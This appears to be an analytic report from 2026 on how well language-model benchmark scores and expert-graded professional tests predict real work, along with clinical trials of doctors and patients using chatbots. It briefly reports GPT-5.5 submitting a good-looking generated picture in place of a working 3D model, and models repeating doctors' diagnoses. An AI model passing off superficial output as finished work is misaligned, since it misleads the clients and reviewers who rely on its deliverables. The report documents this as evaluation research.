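Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in 2026. In spring, the benchmark looked like strong evidence against the models. People could solve all of its games, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% "scandalous". Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same setup.

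The test's designers were also wrong in expecting that even a model that solved the games would need many more actions than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, on the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels. The human figures came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

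Scores on FrontierMath rose nearly as fast. In one of the runs that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes, GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 13%. Epoch later removed seven faulty Tier 4 problems and corrected 12, leaving 41 private ones, but these changes explain only part of the rise to 97.6%. Even if GPT-5 Pro had in fact solved all 12 corrected problems as well as its original six, it would have scored no more than 44% on the new version.

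Contamination is not a convincing explanation either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, but five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once over two runs were among the 20 that Epoch had kept from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of 41 problems, so it must have solved nearly all the withheld ones too.

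ARC-AGI-2 is an older test made up of visual puzzles. Faisal reports that the winning score on its private task set in ARC Prize's annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that because these tasks are fully private, they should in theory stay out of training data.

### Do higher scores predict wider ability?

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the model's ARC result impressive but expected plenty of problems with open-ended work. He also suspected that the model would do best where a computer can check the answer. A single benchmark cannot show whether he is right, partly because different benchmarks can rank models differently. OpenAI's launch figures put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, 97.6% to 87.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard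 questions from many academic subjects, Fable 5.1 led 65.0% to 57.2% when both could use tools.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores for October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, scored 157.

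The leading models have also improved at tasks unrelated to exams, which suggests that their high index scores don't come merely from developers coaching them for exams. One such task is Slay the Spire, a strategy card game in which a model has to click through the screens and plan over long stretches. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly a decade old, so the models' training data contained a lot about it, but they also did reasonably well at a sequel released in 2026. At the sequel's hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games, while top human players win about 95%.

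The index also roughly indicated which models would do best at office work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which did best in Epoch's test of its own work, are both near the top of the index. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally trail the leaders on benchmarks, and they struggled even with the well-defined tasks in Epoch's test. These are only a few comparisons, but they support the view that benchmark gains reflect wider ability.

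The index can therefore help an employer choose between models. But it has no pass mark above which a model can do a researcher's job, and even the top models in Epoch's test fell short of that test's standard. A single score also doesn't show how a model's results vary between benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 made large gains over Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and small ones on others. Opus 5.5 stayed ahead on two tests in which a judge assesses a finished piece of work.

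### From a pass to a replacement

GPT-4's 2023 bar exam result supported the claim that it could answer general questions about American law roughly as well as a typical new lawyer, and that it was better at multiple choice than at writing. The result was not enough to justify letting GPT-4 handle a client's case unsupervised. It got about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong, and the scoring did not weight mistakes by how much they would harm a client. The exam also covers little beyond legal analysis and writing, which took up about 16 hours of a lawyer's 40-hour week, based on Remus and Levy's figures.

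If a model scores close to 100% on a private, carefully checked test, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main thing stopping it from replacing an expert. An employer can then concentrate on whether the model finds the right question in a disorganised file and how serious its rare mistakes are. If clients use the model directly, the employer also has to know whether they can get the right answer from it, because people who consult a model about medicine have not always benefited from its knowledge.

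A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability being tested, because the answer key may be faulty or the software may discard the model's reasoning. An employer who wants to know whether a model can replace a professional needs to give the model real assignments, with the original files and instructions, and have experts judge the results.

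## Professional work graded by experts

Experts have graded the work of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, in two large tests, with very different results. Both tests measure how often experts judge the model's work to be at least as good as a professional's. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) gives its score on OpenAI's GDPval as 74.9%. On the Remote Labor Index it scored 2.5%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Most of the gap seems to come from the kinds of work in each test, but how experts judge that work and how much of it has to be right also matter.

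### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mainly digital occupations with large total wage bills, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. They were chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. An average task takes an expert about seven hours.

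OpenAI released 220 of these tasks publicly and had experts grade models' work on them. A grader from the relevant occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. The grading was only partly blind because the writing could reveal which model produced it. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

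Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 paper, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. The paper's cost analysis counts only outright wins, and gives rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o and 39.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% only months after GPT-5's result.

In the 2025 results, Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where layout matters, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. OpenAI then wrote a prompt that told the model to check an image of each page before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the PowerPoint error rate fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of GPT-5's losses therefore came from not checking its output, which a better prompt could partly correct.

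*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that already existed rather than tasks written by experts. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, bought most of the projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The 240 projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio, game development and data analysis. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

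Evaluators compare the model's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's deliverable is at least as good as the professional's. The best rate rose from 2.5% (about 6 projects) in October 2025 to 15.8% (about 38 projects) by July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher rate, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. These results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

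The scaffold also improved over those months, so the models account for only part of the improvement. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave the models a computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a critic, a separate agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision.

Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more for the same amount of text. If it had spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the professionals' average price. The true figure is lower, since most projects finished under the cap. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the 38 acceptable deliverables among the 202 bad ones.

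One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. Fable 5's version was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. The Center displays three of Fable 5's deliverables, including the ring, and says a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

### Why people still do the grading

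Expert grading is slow and expensive, so both teams tried to automate it. The Center used a leading model as a judge, which opened both deliverables and assessed whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center then set the judge's threshold so that its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' combined rate of 3.3%. The judge still passed far too many deliverables from newer models.

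| Model | Pass rate from human evaluators | Pass rate from the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The match on earlier models was already weak evidence, because a judge can pass the right number of projects while passing the wrong projects. The Center's explanation is that a judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, a skill the agents doing the work also lack.

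In one project, for example, GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which a professional would produce from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a malformed shape with no surface textures. A judge that looks only at the picture will pass the work, and this will happen more often as models get better at making pictures. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help compare two models, but it doesn't measure how much of the work an employer could use.

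GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time. That looks respectable only because the experts agreed with each other just 71% of the time, and random choices between two answers would agree 50% of the time. Professional quality is partly a matter of taste. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) found a similar level of disagreement when pairs of experts ranked answers to difficult business questions. Their rank correlation of 0.34 implies that two experts put the same pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time.

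GDPval used nine comparisons per model for each task, and averaging them removes some of this noise. But random disagreement also pulls win rates towards 50%, which makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse.

Mazeika and colleagues report agreement above 94% for the Remote Labor Index, compared with 71% for GDPval. Comparing the two figures is misleading because almost every Remote Labor Index deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The 94% is therefore little evidence of whether evaluators agree on borderline work, which will matter more as the models improve.

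### How much of the work has to be right

Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, using the requirements a human employee would have to meet. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human help. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements, but none of their work was acceptable.

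One reason is that the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In its pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own setup error for a finding. The experiment could have met every requirement on charts, code and prose, and Epoch would still have had to rerun it. Fable 5.1 had a different problem with a graphic. Despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style, it produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

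Another reason is that the probabilities of meeting each requirement multiply together, as they do for the steps of a long task. Suppose a client needs a deliverable to meet all ten of its requirements, and the model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

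Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern explains why a model can improve for a long time while producing little that an employer would accept, and then become useful quite suddenly. Epoch AI has already seen this with the basic chart-making task that it now partly automates. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the researcher Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own work in February 2026. The models failed every task, and Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. In Hong's November 2026 update, even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index fell short of the standard for employees.

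In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers evaluate AI output on more than 3,000 tasks to find out whether AI ability surges on a small set of tasks at once (a wave) or rises across many tasks together (a tide). MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) reports that the evidence favours the tide.

Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes most of the output as just good enough, which is a lower standard than matching a professional. Steady progress towards that lower standard does not rule out abrupt changes in what a demanding employer will accept. Success rates were also lower in legal and IT jobs than on the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance workers, so the average overstates how well the models did at legal work.

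EuroExec's passing standard falls between these. Its 413 questions describe business situations in Europe, such as a staffing decision in Germany that has to go through a works council. An answer passes if it meets at least 60% of a checklist and averages at least 3 out of 5 for general quality. An answer that met 65% of its checklist could pass in EuroExec, while Epoch rejects work with that score.

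Arnal and colleagues found that Fable 5 met 61.9% of the checklist items on average and solved 56.9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 met 51.5% of the items, about ten points less, but solved 34.1% of the questions. Many answers fall close to the 60% needed to count as solved, so a small difference in quality can make a large difference to the share of questions solved.

Human experts solved 92.4% of a sample of 33 questions, but the comparison with models favours them. The people who wrote the sample answers had also written the questions and their checklists, so they knew exactly what a complete answer had to contain. Question writers had also revised their questions, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. The models also worked without tools or files. A real gap probably remains, because other experts, who did not know which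 answer came from a person, preferred the human answer to every model answer in 74% of cases, but the difference between 92.4% and the model score of 56.9% exaggerates it.

Different scoring rules can also make results from the same test seem contradictory. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a collection of more than 1,000 long professional tasks built with over 250 experts. On the hardest tier, agents fully passed fewer than 1% of tasks on average. A scoring rule that doesn't require a full pass could produce much higher scores on the same test.

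Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks with ten requirements each, and meets all the requirements on two tasks and half of them on the other eight. Its full pass rate is 20%, but it has met 60% of the requirements. Both figures are correct, so a company launching the agent could quote the higher one and a sceptic the lower. A score on Agents' Last Exam also depends on the tier, on whether it is for the best agent or an average of several, and on when the agent took the test, because the developers keep adding tasks. A score under 25% and a score above 50% are comparable only if the scoring method and all these conditions match.

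### How bad the failures are

To find out how serious GPT-5's failures were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to rate its work on tasks where earlier graders had preferred the human professional's version. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong, as with a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 26% were bad, meaning the work was unfit for use. Nearly half were acceptable but weaker than the professional's version, and in 23% of cases the new experts thought GPT-5's version was better.

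These figures make GPT-5 look more useful than its win rate does. If it lost 61% of comparisons and 29% of those losses were unusable, then about 18% of all its deliverables were unusable. An employer who needed adequate work could have used most of the rest. But by the same calculation, almost 2% of its deliverables were catastrophic. Nobody rated the professionals' work in the same way, so it is unclear how much worse these rates are than a person's.

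OpenAI's cost analysis uses the same method as the worked example earlier in this report, but with measured prices. An expert's work on a task costs $361 on average, and reviewing a model's attempt costs $86. GPT-5's own charge is under a dollar. If the expert redoes every task on which GPT-5 does not win, the average cost is about

87 + 361 × (1 − 0.39) ≈ $307

This saves about $54 per task. GPT-4o won so rarely that using it would have raised the cost. If the review cost stayed the same, GPT-5.2's 74.9% rate would lower the total to about $178, half the expert's price.

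The paper notes that its analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. They could easily cancel GPT-5's saving. If reviewers missed one in ten of its catastrophic failures and each cost the firm $30,000, the average loss would be about $55 per task. (This assumes that the expert never makes such a mistake.)

Perrett and colleagues directly measured how large a model's errors were by giving it the task from a 2016 statistics competition. In the competition, teams of statisticians each wrote a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets that they could not see. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the right answers. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, OpenAI's programming model, 20 times and ran each script on all the datasets. They measured the typical error in standard deviations. Statisticians would call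 a treatment effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

| What happened | Scripts out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Errors comparable to the middle of the human field | 8 |
| Larger errors, but not extreme | 4 |
| Typical error between 3 and 2,600 standard deviations | 3 |
| Typical error above 100 billion standard deviations | 2 |
| Crashed | 3 |

None of the scripts matched the best human entries, which were ten years old, and none used Bayesian Additive Regression Trees, a family of methods that has repeatedly done well on this kind of problem. The extreme errors came from subtle mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the observations with the most estimation error. One script produced 95% uncertainty intervals that contained the right answer about 95% of the time, but only because they were about 75 billion standard deviations wide.

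The experiment shows why repeated tries matter. Someone who ran the model once could have got a respectable analysis or a worthless one, and a single score would have hidden this. It is weaker evidence about replacing experts, because it tested one model on one problem and compared raw first attempts with entries that teams had prepared for a competition. A working statistician would test a script before using it, which would expose the crashes and probably the absurd numbers. Scripts with believable errors would be more dangerous in practice, because nobody would have a reason to check them again. The paper also claims that language models cannot reason, which the experiment did not test and which is hard to maintain now that models have proved major theorems.

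### Where models beat practitioners

Models sometimes outscore people, as in *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested knowledge of industrial maintenance. Engineers write rules that trigger an alert when, for example, the temperature in a cooling system passes a limit. A technician then has to decide what to inspect, such as a valve or a belt. The researchers turned 118 such rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about 16 types of equipment. Nine practitioners, who were tested on only a small sample of questions, averaged 45.0%, while the best of 29 models scored 73.6%. Leading models also correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that no practitioner got right.

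The models' advantage may come partly from broader training. A technician who knows one building's chillers well may rarely have worked on a boiler, whereas a model's training data covers both. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, since 58% of the questions concern a single type of equipment, the air handling unit.

The result does not yet show that a model could do the technician's job. A multiple-choice question supplies the possible answers, and the best model lost 13.8 points on a version with up to ten options. When the researchers inverted the conditions so that the original answer became wrong, the best model still chose that answer 63% of the time. Apparently it had learned which repair goes with which kind of alert and did not check whether the conditions held.

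That weakness matters less if the model only suggests what to inspect and the technician does the inspection. A wrong suggestion then wastes only a few minutes, and the model may correctly suggest something the technician would not have thought of. De Silva and colleagues propose using the models as decision support, which would augment technicians rather than replace them.

### How 74.9% and 2.5% fit together

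The main tests differ in what they count as success as well as in the work they cover.

| Test | What counts as success | Model and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | GPT-5.2, late 2025 | 74.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the professional's | GPT-5.2, late 2025 | 2.5% |
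| Remote Labor Index | The same | Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% |
| EuroExec | At least 60% of the checklist and 3 out of 5 for quality | Fable 5, 2026 | 56.9% |
| Epoch's office tasks | Work that Epoch would accept from an employee | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | None acceptable, with 65% of requirements met |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | A full pass | Average of several agents, 2026 | Under 1% |

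Differences in grading standards cannot explain much of the gap between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Both measure whether work is at least as good as a professional's, although GDPval's graders may prefer one of two deliverables without thinking a client would accept either.

Project length alone does not explain the gap between 74.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although the average freelance project took about four times as long as the average GDPval task. Models won less often on longer GDPval tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. With so few successful projects on the Remote Labor Index, a modest effect of length could have gone undetected, but not one large enough to explain the gap. The hours a project takes a person are a poor guide to its difficulty for a model when projects differ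 this much, though they are a better guide within one field, such as programming. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a fast video game is quick for a professional but was beyond the models, while they could finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

The kind of work is a better explanation. Much of GDPval consists of reports, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code, though it also includes some video and design files. The Remote Labor Index has far more design, 3D modelling, animation and audio. An agent doing that work has to operate software made for people, look at the result and notice visual flaws, such as ugly prongs on a ring. Mazeika and colleagues similarly see GDPval as evidence that models can help with tasks common to many professions, not that they can complete whole projects.

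If this explanation is right, the automation rate should rise as models get better at using software. They are improving at it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Clear instructions matter too, though more for office work in general than for this gap. Graders considered 89% of GDPval's tasks well specified, and the freelance briefs also contain what the job requires. Much office work starts with less complete instructions. When OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

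*APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks drawn from the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each takes a professional an hour or two. The agent works in a simulated office where many of the files are irrelevant to the task, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*. GDPval provides the relevant files, so a model that does well on it might do much worse on *APEX-Agents*.

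Each test's designers chose tasks for their own purposes, so none of these percentages is the share of jobs that a model can take over. GDPval favours occupations with high total wages, and the Remote Labor Index reflects the freelance market. *JobBench* (2026) bases its 130 tasks in 35 occupations on a survey of what more than 1,500 workers would like to hand over to AI. A high score would suggest that a model can do work that people want to hand over, even if it couldn't do the rest of their jobs.

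Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing tasks by their share of the economy. Their test, GDPx, covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law, where they expect the most expensive models to be worth the price. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in November 2026 but did badly at software engineering, so even buyers in those fields can't rely on the overall score alone.

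GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out work that requires talking to other people. Their scores therefore probably overstate how well a model could do a whole job, since a consultant or an architect spends part of the week finding out what the client wants. However, the scores may understate how useful a model is as an assistant. For example, Fable 5's ring failed because of its prongs, but a jeweller who received that 3D model might have needed only to reshape them.

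## Trials with doctors, patients, consultants and programmers

A jeweller who receives a nearly finished 3D design from a language model may save hours, or may spend longer repairing it than making a new one. Researchers can find out which by comparing people who work with the language model and people who work without it. If people choose their own group, the comparison is unfair, because those who choose the language model may be more skilled or have easier work. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the language model.

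Some trials also test the model alone, which shows whether the person adds anything. Most of the models in these trials date from 2023 to 2025 and are much weaker than those of December 2026. The results are therefore better evidence of how people use a model's advice than of how good that advice is now.

### Doctors working on written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and the next steps. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and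 the difference could easily be luck. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, its median score was 92%.

GPT-4's 92% is a rubric score from three runs on six cases, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. The rubric gave points for each correct piece of evidence, which favours long, thorough answers. Still, the doctors had access to the same model, and their scores barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial did not measure why. The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions.

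GPT-4 helped more with decisions about treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 92 doctors open questions about managing five patients, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance on a scan. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for doctors without it and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone. These scores look low because the rubric listed every answer that a panel of experts considered reasonable. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, perhaps because it made them stop and think. But the rubric did not penalise wrong answers, so doctors with GPT-4 may have scored better by writing more. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*.

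In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether the doctor or the model should assess a case first. They reused the six cases from the diagnosis trial and instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticise both. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the model's analysis either before or after answering. Doctors who saw it first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after revising their answers.

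| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4, 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, GPT-4, 2023–24 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 with special instructions, 2026 | 75% | 85% if the model went first, 82% if the doctor did | 87% |

The scores in the top row are medians and the others are averages. The gap between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. Seeing the model's analysis first gave a clearer advantage, of 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient.

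GPT-4 alone did about as well on these cases as it had in 2023, so a better model cannot explain why doctors now gained from using it. A more likely explanation is that Everett's doctors had to paste in the whole case, whereas doctors in the earlier trial chose how much to tell GPT-4.

The model often repeated the doctor's diagnoses when the doctor answered first. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the model did. Everett and colleagues think the model was anchoring on the doctor's answer. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the model analyse the case before giving it the doctor's view. Among the doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the model, but fell in 8%.

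### A comparison on emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors on the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At each of three stages, the model and the doctors suggested diagnoses using only what the record contained by then. Two other doctors graded the suggestions and could rarely tell which came from a model. The table shows how often the suggestions included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

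| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model led the better doctor by nine patients at triage and two at admission. This was a comparison and not a randomised trial of care, since the model's answers did not affect any patient's treatment. It also put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they normally see and hear the patient but here had only the text. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor at the University of Surrey, said the press release was too optimistic in saying that AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often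 about who needs care immediately and who can go home, rather than the exact diagnosis. Microsoft's similar claim for its diagnostic system also rests on written cases.

The paper also tested a preview version of the model, o1-preview, on the cases from both of Goh's trials. On the treatment cases, its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone and 41% for doctors who had used GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues did not test doctors working with o1-preview, so it is unknown how much better doctors would have done with it than with GPT-4.

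The results were weaker on "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor has to rule out. In a set of teaching cases, o1-preview typically listed 92% of them, not significantly more than GPT-4 or the doctors did. An average diagnostic score can therefore improve without a clear reduction in the most harmful errors.

### Patients asking a chatbot

Unlike doctors, most patients do not know which symptoms matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 British adults in the autumn of 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They then named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned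 participants to consult OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group named one in a little under half of cases, with odds 1.76 times as high. The groups chose the right course of action about equally often, around 43% of the time. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time on that task, so many participants would still have chosen wrongly even if they had communicated perfectly with the models.

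The transcripts show where the correct knowledge was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one at some point while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Performance fell by about 26 percentage points between the scenario and the conversation, often because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

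Accuracy fell by at least 34 more points between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were relevant, only slightly more than if they had chosen among the models' suggestions at random.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

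A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on exams and simulated patients would have missed these problems and greatly overestimated how much it helped. Models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about conditions for which fewer than 20% of their users got the scenario right. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

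The participants were not ill, and most of the conditions were common, so a web search works fairly well for them. Current models have more medical knowledge, and a model that reliably asked about missing symptoms could recover much of the information lost in these conversations. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will help real users more or only widen the gap between the model's knowledge and what users learn from it.

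### Trials in working clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The University of Birmingham, in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, describes it as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves results for patients. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often work without a senior doctor, staffed the clinics. The trial randomly assigned some of the 103 officers an assistant built on GPT-4o, which read their notes during consultations and offered advice unprompted. The officers saw 9,691 patients.

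Treatment failed within 14 days, the trial's main outcome, for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. The two groups of officers were spread differently across clinics. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more, which rules out a large benefit or a large increase in failures, but not a modest benefit. The trial was too small to detect rare, serious harm.

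The officers' notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the officer had the assistant. An earlier study at the same chain of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with a similar tool. But most patients in primary care recover regardless of what the clinician writes in the notes, so better decisions may have little visible effect within two weeks.

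The effect may also have been small because officers did not follow good advice. The assistant raised a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

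*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with expert reviews of notes. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers with a three-year diploma examined patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated each patient separately, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. The doctor then assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The main comparison is therefore between two plans for the same patient, not between randomly assigned groups of patients.

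The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said the comments were helpful. University doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative. It also led them to order tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative.

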